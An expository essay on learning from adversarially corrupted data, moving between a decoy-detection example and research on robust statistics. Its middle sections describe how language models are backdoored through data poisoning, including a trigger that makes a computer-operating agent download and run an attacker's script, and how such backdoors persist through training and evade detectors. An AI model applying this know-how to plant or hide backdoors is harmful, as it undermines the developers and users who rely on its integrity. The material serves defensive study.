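If the trigger occurs in a share q of the inputs from which a tester draws at random, the chance that n tests all miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of meeting it at least once, she needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q

Suppose the trigger for a language model is a common word that appears in one prompt out of fifty. Then q is 2%, and about 150 tests are enough. Now suppose the trigger is a sequence of three random words from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, such sequences, and a prompt of 100 words has 98 places where one could start. If the words in prompts were random too, q would be about 8 × 10⁻¹³, and the tester would need 3.8 trillion prompts. At a thousand a second, that would take about 120 years. Real prompts make her task harder, because three unrelated words hardly ever follow one another in ordinary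 text.

A test reveals a backdoor only if the input contains the trigger, the model reacts to it, and the tester notices the reaction. If a backdoor fires on only a tenth of the inputs that contain its trigger, the tester needs ten times as many tests as she would if it fired on all of them.

Some triggers are much easier to set off by accident. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports tests of three language models with a backdoor that leaks data, using 5,000 ordinary prompts. A one-word trigger activated the backdoor on 0.8% to 1.2% of the prompts, depending on the model, and a three-word trigger on 0.1% to 0.2%. By the 3/q rule, 1,500 to 3,000 ordinary prompts would probably expose the three-word version, if the tester could see the data leave. The attackers chose the trigger words for their meaning, and such words probably occur together more often than random ones. *Lethe*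 (2025) also describes triggers that have no fixed words and are instead a topic or a style of writing.

All these counts assume that the trigger appears in tests as often as in use. The analyst's opponent decides when the tape appears, and can keep it in a warehouse until it is needed. Until then q is zero, and the analyst won't detect the triggered behaviour however many field recordings she collects.

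### What 250 documents can do

It would be hard for an attacker to plant a backdoor through the analyst's ten recordings, because the few-shot attack that worked had to alter all 25 support images. Her feature extractor is more exposed because it learned from millions of images that she never saw. The best evidence on how many of those images an attacker would have to falsify comes from language models.

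Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tried to make models produce gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of a genuine document, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random *tokens* (words or parts of words).

They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for efficient training. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model and data, they inserted 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at random places in separate runs, and repeated each run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

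They measured success by how much *perplexity* increased after the trigger. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and an increase of more than 50 means the text is noticeably broken. By the end of training, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 documents, but they saw no successful attack with 100.

The largest model trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, yet 250 poisoned documents worked about equally well on both. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

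Souly and colleagues then took a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, halfway through its training, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned samples from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model was trained on. When they put many in the same training step, the attack needed more of them, perhaps because a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

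The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a finished language model into an assistant. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 samples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned samples the attack needed. Experiments on GPT-3.5-turbo, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, gave similar results.

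The fine-tuned Llama models mostly ignored phrases that resembled the trigger, so a tester who tried a similar phrase would usually have learned nothing. Other backdoors are less precise. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful responses, and that a trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. Testers can't rely on this imprecision, because an attacker can reduce it by including similar phrases with normal answers in the poisoned data.

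### Does further training remove it?

When Souly and colleagues continued training the language-switching models on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned samples, but they compared only three mixtures and drew no general rule. They did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the safety training developers do before release. They also warned that more complicated behaviour might require more poisoned data.

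Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They tried to make a computer-operating model issue a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token training set, trained models of three sizes on it from scratch, then gave them three stages of clean training, the last using reinforcement learning on computer tasks.

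One trigger was a string of ten unusual punctuation marks. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a computer at that company. The table shows the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command after all the clean training.

| Parameters | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
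| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The poisoned documents behind these figures stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software fix. Documents written as conversations with the model were much less effective, at 3.2% and 0.0% for the largest model. Without the trigger, poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples. After pretraining, the largest poisoned model scored 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

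The file path also shows how much q can differ between a test and real use. It would be close to zero in a public collection of test prompts, but could be very high among requests from someone at the targeted company.

This doesn't mean that 250 documents could plant such a command. In this experiment, a share of 0.1% was about 500,000 documents. With the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts after training on 2,500 poisoned documents, and on 0.8% after training on 50,000. The drop is probably noise, since each figure comes from a single run. Hu and colleagues also gave every model the same amount of text, so they couldn't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) had already cautioned that Souly's result does not prove that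 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex plan for stealing data, and the new figures support that caution.

### A small sample inside a large one

Honest documents can't outweigh a backdoor the way thousands of honest recordings would outweigh the analyst's two false ones, because no honest document contains the trigger. Only the poisoned documents show the model what follows the trigger, so the contamination rate among inputs containing it is 100%.

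The owner of a huge data set therefore has the same problem as the analyst, because a few hundred samples decide what the model does in one situation, and an opponent may have written all of them. The analyst can at least look at all ten of her recordings, but the owner has far more to check. If training documents average 1,000 tokens, the 13-billion-parameter model learned from about 260 million documents, of which roughly one in a million was poisoned. By the 3/q rule, someone picking documents at random would have to read about three million for a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document.

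### Backdoors that no test can find

A defender who can't find the trigger by chance might inspect the model itself. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that detecting a backdoor this way is also infeasible for some models. In the paper's example, the attacker is a company that trains a loan classifier for a bank, then sells applicants a tiny change to their application that guarantees approval.

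One construction uses a digital signature, which is created with a secret key and checked with a public key. The company adds a component that treats some digits of each application as a signature of the rest, and changes the model's answer if the signature is valid. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original give different answers. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. This method can put a backdoor in any classifier, but it doesn't hide the signature check from someone who examines the network's parts.

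The other construction withstands inspection as well. It concerns a network with one hidden layer, whose answer is the sign of

Σ w_i · cos(2π(g_i · x + b_i))

where x is the input, the g_i and b_i are random numbers, and training sets only the weights w_i. The company draws the g_i from a slightly different distribution, built around a secret vector, so that adding this vector to any input shifts every cosine by about half a period. Because cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, and so does the answer.

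To tell these numbers from ordinary random ones, a defender would have to solve a problem called *continuous learning with errors*. It is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers use to build encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. This is true even if the defender has all the weights and training data. But anyone who obtains the same input with and without the change can subtract one from the other and learn the secret.

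The proof has little bearing on ordinary poisoning, in which an attacker slips samples into someone else's data but does not control the training. The attacker in the proof does the training, using honest data and the correct procedure, and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that poisoned data would probably leave detectable traces, and cited the spectral method for finding marked images. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that later proofs cover more realistic networks, including pretrained image models, but the attacker constructs the weights in those proofs too.

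Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that poisoning through labels can't achieve this kind of secrecy. If an attacker installs a backdoor by training a model on labelled examples, and the backdoor also works on new triggers, then the training procedure has learned the rule for recognising triggers from those examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too, so the attacker can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way.

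Kaneko tested hidden triggers using sequences of sixteen numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the simple rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by its own secret weight and added the results, and the sequence was a trigger if the remainder after dividing the sum by 1,024 was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, four language models learned the simple rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. On the hard rule, both sides did no better than guessing, with about 50% accuracy, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

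This is reassuring only to a defender who already has examples of the trigger, perhaps from an earlier incident. The analyst has none, and getting them is the difficult part. The argument also doesn't cover attackers who optimise the poisoned inputs as well as their labels.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares defences that remove a backdoor nobody has detected to washing your hands without checking for germs first. The idea for these defences comes from methods for correcting faulty programs.

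Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but gives a wrong answer for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add 20 and 30, the user picks a random number, such as 47, and has the program compute 20 + 47, which is 67, and 30 − 47, which is 83 modulo 100. She then has it add 67 and 83, which gives 50. All three answers are right at least 55% of the time, so if she repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common result, she will almost always get the right sum without knowing which inputs the program gets wrong.

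Goldwasser and colleagues apply the same trick to models of quantities that follow a nearly straight-line rule. To find the value for a suspicious input, the defender

1. picks two random points that lie on a straight line with that input,
2. asks the model for its values at those two points,
3. extends the line through these values to the suspicious input, and
4. repeats this with other pairs and takes the median.

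If the model gives 3 at point 1 and 7 at point 3, the value at point 5 should be 11, whatever the model outputs there. The defender chooses the other points so that each one, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random input. The attacker can't have corrupted many such inputs without harming the model's general accuracy.

An older method adds random noise to the input several times and averages the answers. The 2022 paper showed that this can neutralise a backdoor if the noise is larger than the change that triggers it. But an attacker who knows the amount of noise can use a larger change. The 2024 paper points out that an attacker can also corrupt every input near its target. Testing the model on distant inputs avoids this second attack.

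The basic version of the guarantee requires the model's answers to most ordinary inputs to be 20n times as accurate as the answer the defender wants, where n is the number of dimensions. For a vector of 512 numbers, that is a factor of 10,240. Goldwasser and colleagues have similar methods for polynomials and for some simple yes-or-no rules, such as shallow decision trees, but not for arbitrary classifiers.

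They also assume that the attacker controls the model but not the world it describes. The analyst's opponent designs the decoys and decides where they stand, so the opponent influences both the model and the world. She would also first have to confirm that the model is accurate on average, which takes on the order of 1/ε² honest random samples for an error rate of ε. For an error rate of 5%, that is about 400 samples if the constant is 1, far more than she has.

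### Reconstructing the trigger

Methods for recovering triggers from a suspect model used to work poorly. Khilar reports that in one competition, gradient-based methods recovered about 16% of the triggers, roughly the same as guessing random sentences. A scanner that Bullwinkel and others published in 2026 does much better. It samples text from the model without a prompt and searches that text for the trigger, because models tend to repeat parts of their training data. It detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms. With only 41 backdoored models tested, the true miss rate could still be as high as 24%, by the exact binomial bound.

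The scanner works only if the model has memorised the trigger word for word. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests this premise on a backdoor that fired when a user seemed obsessed with a fictional world such as Harry Potter's. Only one of 512 samples from the model was related to the backdoor, and that sample would not have set it off.

Triggers with several parts are also harder to reconstruct. Kaneko used an older method, Piccolo, to propose likely triggers for a backdoor that required several strings at once, then labelled each proposal by how the model responded. This produced examples good enough to learn the rule when the backdoor required up to eight strings, but usually failed to do so within the 10,000 examples allowed when it required ten.

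Khilar's own method works without running the suspect model. It subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each token in the vocabulary. Some tokens score high after any fine-tuning, so the method compares each token's score with its scores from a few clean fine-tuned models (five are enough) and returns the token that stands out most. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" out of 49,152 candidates.

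In Khilar's tests, the method named a correct token for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models and flagged none of six clean models. Six is too few to say much about false alarms, because a method that wrongly flags 39% of clean models would still flag none of six about 5% of the time. Khilar also built attacks that beat the method. The most effective one penalised the suspicious pattern during training, which hid the trigger from the method and left the backdoor working every time. The experiments used an artificial task and models with fewer than a billion parameters.

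Poisoning may be harder to detect from the weights of larger models. Khilar cites classifiers that judge from the weights whether a small set of added parameters is poisoned. On models with 1.5 billion parameters, the classifiers rated every poisoned set as more suspicious than every clean one, but on models with 7 billion, they rated a random poisoned set as more suspicious than a random clean one only 65% of the time. Some of the classifiers also needed hundreds of known examples to learn from, which is a problem when trusted data is scarce.

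### Repair with few clean samples

*Fine-pruning*, a repair method from 2018, needs no knowledge of the trigger. The defender runs clean samples through the network, removes the neurons that stay inactive, and trains the rest a little more. Neurons that respond only to the trigger should be among those removed.

With few clean samples, the defender also removes neurons that respond to rare but genuine inputs. Suppose one neuron recognises rocket launchers, which make up 5% of vehicles in the field. Ten random recordings would include no launchers 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), so the neuron would stay inactive and the defender would remove it along with the backdoor. With 59 recordings, the chance of this falls below 5%, in line with the 3/q rule, where q is now the share of vehicles that are launchers.

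Finding traces of a trigger inside a model doesn't guarantee that the model can be repaired either. Khilar restored the original value of every weight the method had examined, but the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the response. Removing certain other features suppressed it.

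Three stages of further training on clean samples, the obvious alternative, did not remove Hu's backdoors. A malicious trainer can even guarantee that a backdoor survives further gradient-based training. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that anyone can convert a neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers and stays exactly the same under such training.

### Catching the trigger in use

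A defender who can't find or remove a backdoor can still try to detect when it is triggered. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) presents a detector that needs only 50 clean prompts to set its threshold, which is chosen so that about 5% of clean prompts should raise an alarm. That rate may be tolerable when triggers are common, but if only one prompt in a million contains the trigger, there will be about 50,000 false alarms for every real one.

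In a common technique for speeding up language models, a small "draft" model guesses the next few tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses the rejections to detect triggers, because the large model rejects more guesses when a trigger changes its behaviour. In the main experiments, at most 0.3% of triggered queries looked normal by this measure. Most of the clean queries that looked suspicious had short answers. The test can fail if the draft model has learned the same backdoor, because the two models then agree on the malicious answer.

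The analyst could similarly train two classifiers, each using a feature extractor from a different organisation. If one labels a taped tank "decoy" and the other labels it "real", a person should look at the recording. She should expect false alarms, because two classifiers trained on ten recordings will disagree fairly often even if nobody has tampered with either. The check is of little use if both extractors were trained on the same web images, since one set of poisoned images could then have affected both.

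## Obtaining observations the adversary did not shape

With her ten recordings, the analyst can't certify a label for an object that scores 7.5 on the heat scale. Four more recordings would settle the matter if she knew that the opponent had no hand in them. Suppose she gets two typical recordings of each class, scoring 4 and 4 for the decoys and 10 and 10 for the real vehicles. The sorted distances from the object are then:

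- to the real vehicles, 1.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 7.5
- to the decoys, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 4.5

One false recording per class can move each median by one place, to 2.5 and 3.5, so the label is still "real". If the opponent could also have falsified the four new recordings, up to three per class may be false, and she cannot certify anything.

Trusted samples like these are usually hard to get. They also have to resemble what the sensor will detect in the field, and a captured tank measured in a warehouse may not. It therefore matters how much she can do with very few of them.

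### When most of the data are false

If the adversary controls half of the data or more, no method can be sure to find the right answer, because the false samples can look exactly like honest samples of something else. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, studied two ways to learn in that situation. In *list-decodable learning*, an idea they took from earlier work on clustering, the learner returns a short list of answers with a guarantee that at least one is close to the truth. In *semi-verified learning*, which they introduced, the learner also has a few trusted samples and uses them to choose among the answers.

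Suppose someone offers the analyst an archive of fifty decoy recordings, of which only ten are honest. The heat scores fall into five tight groups of ten, with averages of 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16. She can't tell which group is honest, but if honest decoys score close together, their average must be near one of those five numbers, because a sixth candidate would need ten more recordings. A single trusted decoy that scores 4.6 then picks out the group at 4.

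In general, false samples either resemble the honest ones, in which case they do little harm, or differ from them and form groups of their own. Charikar and colleagues prove that if a share α of the samples is honest, the list needs at most

1 / ((1 − ε) · α)

answers, rounded down, where ε is a number up to ½ that the learner chooses. With 20% of the data honest, that is five answers if ε is below 1/6 and ten if ε is ½. The shorter list is less accurate. For an average, the distance from the truth to the nearest answer is at most a constant times

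√(log(2/α) / (α · ε))

standard deviations. If the constant were 1, this would be 4.8 for the list of ten and 8.5 for a list of five with ε at 0.16. Honest decoys have a standard deviation of about 0.8 on the heat scale, so even the better figure allows an error of nearly four units, and the border is only three units from the decoys' average. The tidy groups in the example make the problem much easier than the worst case.

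The method also needs at least d/α samples, where d is the number of dimensions. That is five samples for a heat score but 2,560 for a vector of 512 numbers. It also works better for estimating averages than for training classifiers. Charikar and colleagues found that, for a standard way of training linear classifiers, their general bound guarantees almost nothing, because a model that ignores its input satisfies it.

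### How many trusted samples it takes to choose

Choosing among candidates takes few trusted samples. Suppose the analyst has five candidate classifiers, one of which is always right, while each of the others mislabels half of all objects. Each trusted recording eliminates about half of the remaining wrong candidates. After seven recordings, the chance that any wrong one survives is at most 4/2⁷, or 3.1%. Doubling the list to ten candidates requires about one more recording. This is why Charikar and colleagues put the number of trusted samples needed for a list of m answers at the order of log m, though in some settings they need only one.

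Eliminating candidates that are nearly right takes more trusted recordings. If each wrong classifier mislabels only one object in ten, the analyst needs 42 trusted recordings to choose among five candidates.

If a relay that served three of her five flights may have been compromised, then k = 6, and she can make her own list of candidate classifiers. There are ten ways to choose two of the five flights, and one of those pairs is wholly honest. She can train a classifier on each pair's four recordings and use trusted recordings to choose among the ten. Charikar and colleagues describe a general version of this method. If two trusted samples would be enough to learn from, and 20% of the untrusted data are honest, then one in 25 random pairs of untrusted samples will work just as well, and the learner only has to find out which.

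If the analyst has eight trusted recordings and only needs to learn a temperature threshold, training directly on those recordings is the better plan. The untrusted data become worth using when the model has many more parameters than there are trusted samples.

Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, show how far this can go. Earlier methods produced short lists whose best answer could still be more than a standard deviation off, and the only way to improve on that is to accept a longer list. For bell-shaped data with a known spread, an error of ε standard deviations requires a list of about

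L = exp(log²(1/α) / ε²)

answers, up to a constant in the exponent, and no method can manage with a substantially shorter one. The length doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. Choosing from the list takes on the order of log(L)/ε² trusted samples. The table gives the figures for 20% honest data if every constant is 1.

| Error, in standard deviations | Answers on the list | Trusted samples needed to choose | Trusted samples needed without the list, 512 dimensions |
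|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 3 | 512 |
| 0.5 | 32,000 | 41 | 2,048 |
| 0.25 | 10¹⁸ | 663 | 8,192 |

In one dimension, the last column would read 1, 4 and 16, so the list would not be worth making. In 512 dimensions, the list removes the need for most of the trusted samples, but only if untrusted data are very plentiful. By the same rough arithmetic, the method of Chen and colleagues needs more than ten million untrusted samples for an error of 1, and more than anyone could collect for an error of 0.5. The paper establishes what is possible in principle but doesn't give the analyst a practical method.

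### Why grouping by source helps

Most analysts can add sources more easily than they can get trusted samples. Suppose an analyst wants to know what share of the enemy's vehicles are decoys. A hundred observers each report on a hundred vehicles, and twenty of them work for the enemy. If half of the vehicles are decoys and those twenty observers call every vehicle a decoy, the pooled reports give 60%, ten points too high.

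Now suppose she groups the reports by observer. Honest observers' figures will vary by chance around 50%, with a standard deviation of five points, so an observer who reports 100% is ten standard deviations above the average. To pass as honest, the false observers have to stay within about two standard deviations, which limits them to about 60%. Twenty of them can then raise the overall figure by only two points. If each observer reports on 2,500 objects, the standard deviation falls to one point, and the false observers can shift the result by only 0.4 points.

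Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, proved that this holds generally. If a share η of the sources is false and each source supplies m samples, the error can be as low as a constant times

η / √m

compared with η when nobody knows which samples came from the same source. Their example is a company that learns from millions of phones which word people mean when they mistype another. Each person supplies far too little data to learn from alone, and some may be trying to embarrass the company. Adding more people can't push the error below this level. Each honest source's figure is itself uncertain by about 1/√m, so the false sources can make up the difference between two nearby answers. Honest sources may also differ from one another, as when observers in two regions see different mixtures of vehicles. That difference adds to the error, and more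 sources don't remove it either.

Qiao and Valiant's proof covers only cases where fewer than one source in 900 is false. Jain and Orlitsky (2019), in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches*, devised a faster method that works in principle for any share below a half:

1. Pick a category, or a group of categories, and calculate what share of each source's samples falls in it.
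2. Find the median of these shares.
3. Give each source a score of zero if it is close to the median, and otherwise the square of its distance.
4. Delete sources at random, with high scores more likely to go, until the total score is low.
5. Repeat with other groups of categories.

Each deletion in step 4 removes a false source with a probability of at least 95%. In simulations with up to 49% of the sources false, the method did nearly as well as one given a list of the sources to ignore. The proven guarantee is much weaker. With 20% of the observers false, it ensures an error below ten points only if each observer reports on about 16,000 objects. The proof also uses a loose definition of "close to the median", which means within 63 points when each observer reports on 100 objects.

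### When a corrupted source does lasting harm

In *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) proved that, given enough labelled samples from each source, a learner can get arbitrarily close to the best classifier in the family it is choosing from, provided that fewer than half of the sources are false. No such guarantee is possible for a single data set with a fixed share of false samples.

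Their method measures the distance between every pair of sources. It calculates each rule's error rate on both sources, and the distance is the largest difference across all the rules in the family. A heat threshold of 7 might mislabel 5% of one flight's recordings, 8% of another's and 45% of a third's, which puts the third flight at least 37 points from the others. The method keeps each source that is close to at least half of the rest, and trains on all the sources it keeps. A false source can pass this filter only if it resembles an honest one, in which case it does little damage.

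Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error above that of the best rule is

1/√(number of honest samples) + η/√m

The second term comes from the false sources. Suppose the analyst can make a thousand recordings, and one flight in five is false however she plans them. With five flights of 200 recordings, the formula gives 3.5% + 1.4%, or about 5%. With 500 flights of two recordings, it gives 3.5% + 14.1%, or nearly 18%, because two recordings are too few to judge a flight by. A single flight of 200 recordings that she knew to be honest would give 7%, so she does better using all five flights, even though one is false.

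The formula assumes that recordings from the same flight are independent, but they share the same weather. Five long flights therefore provide less information than the formula implies, and she should aim for several flights in varied conditions, with a good number of recordings from each.

Konstantinov and colleagues also show what happens if she ignores their advice. If she merges all the recordings and forgets which flight they came from, the opponent can, in some cases, keep the error above

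η / (8 · (1 − η))

with a probability of more than 5%, whatever the amount of data. That is 3.1% when a fifth of the flights are false. If she keeps the flights separate but never gets more than m recordings from each, an error of η/(8m) can remain in the same sense, even with infinitely many flights. These are small numbers, but they don't shrink. They do vanish if the *number* of false flights stays fixed while the total grows, since η then falls towards zero. An opponent who learned of one flight does no lasting harm to an analyst who can add a hundred more that it doesn't know about.

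### Borrowing from earlier tasks

The analyst may have older data on other vehicles. *Meta-learning* finds what many related tasks have in common, so that a new task needs fewer examples. A pretrained feature extractor serves the same purpose on a much larger scale.

Kong, Somani and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Meta-learning for Mixed Linear Regression with Small Batches*, studied a case simple enough for proofs. Each task is to predict a number from d measurements with a linear formula, and there are only a few different formulas. For instance, an engine's temperature might depend on the weather, the time since it stopped and so on, in one of two ways according to the type of engine. Their method

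1. uses tasks with very few examples to find the small set of directions in which the formulas differ,
2. sorts the tasks with more examples into groups along those directions, which gives a rough formula for each group, and
3. assigns the remaining tasks to the groups and refines the formulas.

For a new vehicle, the analyst then only has to decide which formula applies. Otherwise, with 50 measurements, she would have to estimate 50 numbers from a handful of recordings.

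In their model of attack, the adversary inspects all the past tasks and completely replaces a share of them, and it does best to concentrate on one formula. If it can replace 5% of the past tasks, it can corrupt 10% of the tasks for one type of engine when there are two equally common types, and half when there are ten. The error in every formula can therefore stay below ε only if the false share is not much more than ε divided by the number of formulas. Kong and colleagues reach this limit, up to logarithmic factors, but their proof applies only when ε is smaller than one over the cube of the number of formulas. That allows roughly 6% of the past tasks to be false when there are two formulas, and one in 10,000 when there are ten.

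Old data reduce the number of new recordings the analyst needs, but they also give the opponent another target. A false formula learned from old data would mislead her about every later vehicle of that type, and even genuine new recordings might only lead her to select it. Data from before the conflict, or about another country's vehicles, are safer than last year's recordings of the same opponent. Earlier tasks also cannot help much with a decoy built on a new principle, because the method assumes that the new task follows one of the old formulas.

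### Choosing at random what to observe

An opponent who knows where the drone will go needs to stage only the scenes it will record. Suppose there are twenty sites with decoys and the analyst records five. If the opponent knows which five, it can plant one false recording by heating one decoy, or make most of the recordings false by heating three. If the analyst picks the five sites at random and keeps them secret, a heated decoy has a 25% chance of appearing in her data. The table shows how many sites the opponent must then stage for at least a 95% chance of success.

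| The opponent's aim | Sites known in advance | Five of twenty sites, drawn at random |
|---|---|---|
| At least one false recording | 1 | 9 |
| At least three of the five false | 3 | 16 |

If the opponent stages only three scenes, as before, it gets its majority less than 1% of the time. If the analyst draws from 100 sites, the opponent would have to stage 45 to be 95% sure of at least one false recording. The analyst still makes only five recordings, so almost all the extra work falls on the opponent.

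Farchi, Shehory and Barash (2019), in *Defending via strategic ML selection*, analysed a similar game over measurements instead of places. They sort the measurements into interchangeable groups, so the learner can use any one measurement from each group. For the analyst, a group might be heat, noise and vibration, each of which can show whether an engine is running. The adversary tampers with one measurement per group. If both sides choose at random, the adversary hits the measurement in use with probability 1/|B|, where |B| is the size of the group, and neither side can do better by choosing differently.

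The defence reduces accuracy only slightly if the measurements are interchangeable. Farchi and colleagues tested this, in what they describe as an early-stage study, with 1,000 small pictures of clothing, each with 784 pixels. A classifier that used every pixel was right 79% of the time, and one that used a random pixel from each of 250 to 300 groups was right 77% of the time. The groups had about three pixels each, so an adversary that altered one pixel per group would have altered the one the classifier used about a third of the time. An adversary able to alter all three would not need to know which one was chosen.

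Random flights don't help if heaters are cheap enough to put in every decoy. They also fail if the opponent can hear the drone coming and switch on a heater in time, so the analyst has to keep her choice of sites secret until it is too late to stage anything. She should use dice or a computer to choose, since people who try to vary their habits tend to fall into patterns. An opponent that cares about one launcher can put all its effort into the few sites where launchers stand. If she needs to know about launchers, she should draw a separate random sample from those sites.

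### Learning an opponent's preferences

The analyst can also study the opponent, for example by learning which sites it prefers for decoys. An opponent that notices may behave oddly on purpose. In *Learning and Planning in the Feature Deception Problem*, Shi, Procaccia and colleagues (2019) worked out how much of this behavior a learner can tolerate in computer security.

In their model, a defender controls how each computer on a network looks to an intruder, such as which operating system it appears to run. The intruder picks a computer with a probability proportional to

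exp(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

where the x's are the visible features and the w's are the intruder's preferences. The defender wants to learn the w's, so that the important machines can be made to look dull and the decoys attractive. If two computers look identical except that one seems to run Windows, and intruders attack that one three times as often, the preference for Windows is log 3, or 1.1. With m features, m such arrangements are enough. The defender doesn't have to wait for them to arise, because a *honeynet*, a network of decoy computers, lets her set up whichever comparison she needs.

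Now suppose that the true rates of attack on the two computers are 30% and 10%, and the intruder diverts 5% of all attacks from the preferred computer to the other. The rates become 25% and 15%, and the ratio falls from 3 to 1.7. Features that rarely attract attacks are the easiest to misrepresent, since a few false attacks change their rate a great deal. Shi and colleagues prove that the defender still learns the intruder's scores to within a factor of 1 + 3ε if the false share in each arrangement is at most

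ε · ρ / (4 · α · m)

Here ρ is the smallest probability with which the intruder attacks any computer, and α, which is not the honest share above, measures how badly the arrangements separate the features. With well-chosen arrangements, α is at most 1. With five features, ρ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the tolerated share is 0.05%, or one false attack in 2,000, and the learned scores may be off by 30%.

This is a very small tolerance, and the theorem also requires over 600,000 attacks per arrangement if its constant is 1. Far fewer were enough in experiments without false attacks, so the theorem may also understate the tolerance, but the paper doesn't report a test of this. In practice, the intruder has a reason to limit its deception, because every false attack is one that it doesn't make on a computer it wants. The theorem also assumes fixed preferences, so it doesn't cover an intruder who changes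 its mind once the defender rearranges the network.

### Retraining on data the adversary keeps producing

If the analyst retrains her classifier every month, the opponent can respond to each version, and small distortions can build up. Suppose she collects five new decoy recordings a month and accepts those within 2 units of last month's average. Every honest decoy scores 4. An opponent who controls one recording in five makes it as hot as the filter allows:

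- In the first month the false decoy scores 6, and the average rises from 4 to 4.4.
- In the second month it can score 6.4, and the average rises to 4.48.
- After that the average creeps towards 4.5 and stops, because the four honest recordings keep pulling it back.

If a fraction η of the recordings is false and the filter allows a distance of r, the total drift is η · r/(1 − η). This is less than r as long as η is below one half, and the honest recordings continue to pass.

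If the opponent controls three of the five, the average rises to 5.2, then 5.9, then 6.4. By the fourth month, the honest decoys are more than 2 units away, so the filter discards them and keeps only the false ones. The opponent can then raise the average by 2 units every month. Huang and colleagues described an attack on an internet traffic monitor that worked in this gradual way. In reality, honest scores vary, so the filter starts discarding the lower-scoring honest decoys earlier. It discards a decoy that scores 3 as soon as the average passes 5.

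The remedy is to compare new recordings with a fixed set of trusted ones instead of with last month's model. If the centre of the filter stays at 4, the enemy can move the average by at most η · r, which is 0.4 with one false recording in five and 1.2 with three. But real changes also look like attacks. If the enemy switches to a new decoy that genuinely scores 7, the filter will always reject it. The analyst therefore needs fresh trusted recordings, even if only a few a year, to decide when to move the centre.

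Retraining also creates a risk if the classifier influences what she collects. Suppose she sends people to inspect only objects labelled "real", and assumes the "decoy" labels are correct when she retrains. A launcher mislabelled as a decoy then enters the training set as a decoy, which makes the classifier more likely to mislabel the next one. She can find these errors by having someone inspect a random 5% of the objects labelled "decoy". If 59 launchers have been mislabelled, this gives her a 95% chance of finding at least one.

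Her reactions can also reveal the classifier's border. If she strikes whatever it labels "real", the opponent can put out decoys of different temperatures and see which ones she hits. The opponent knows that the border lies between 4 and 10, so halving the range with each decoy locates it to within 0.1 after six. Retraining helps only if it moves the border by more than 0.1. She can slow the search by randomly sparing some objects labelled "real", because a decoy's survival then no longer proves that it scored below the border.
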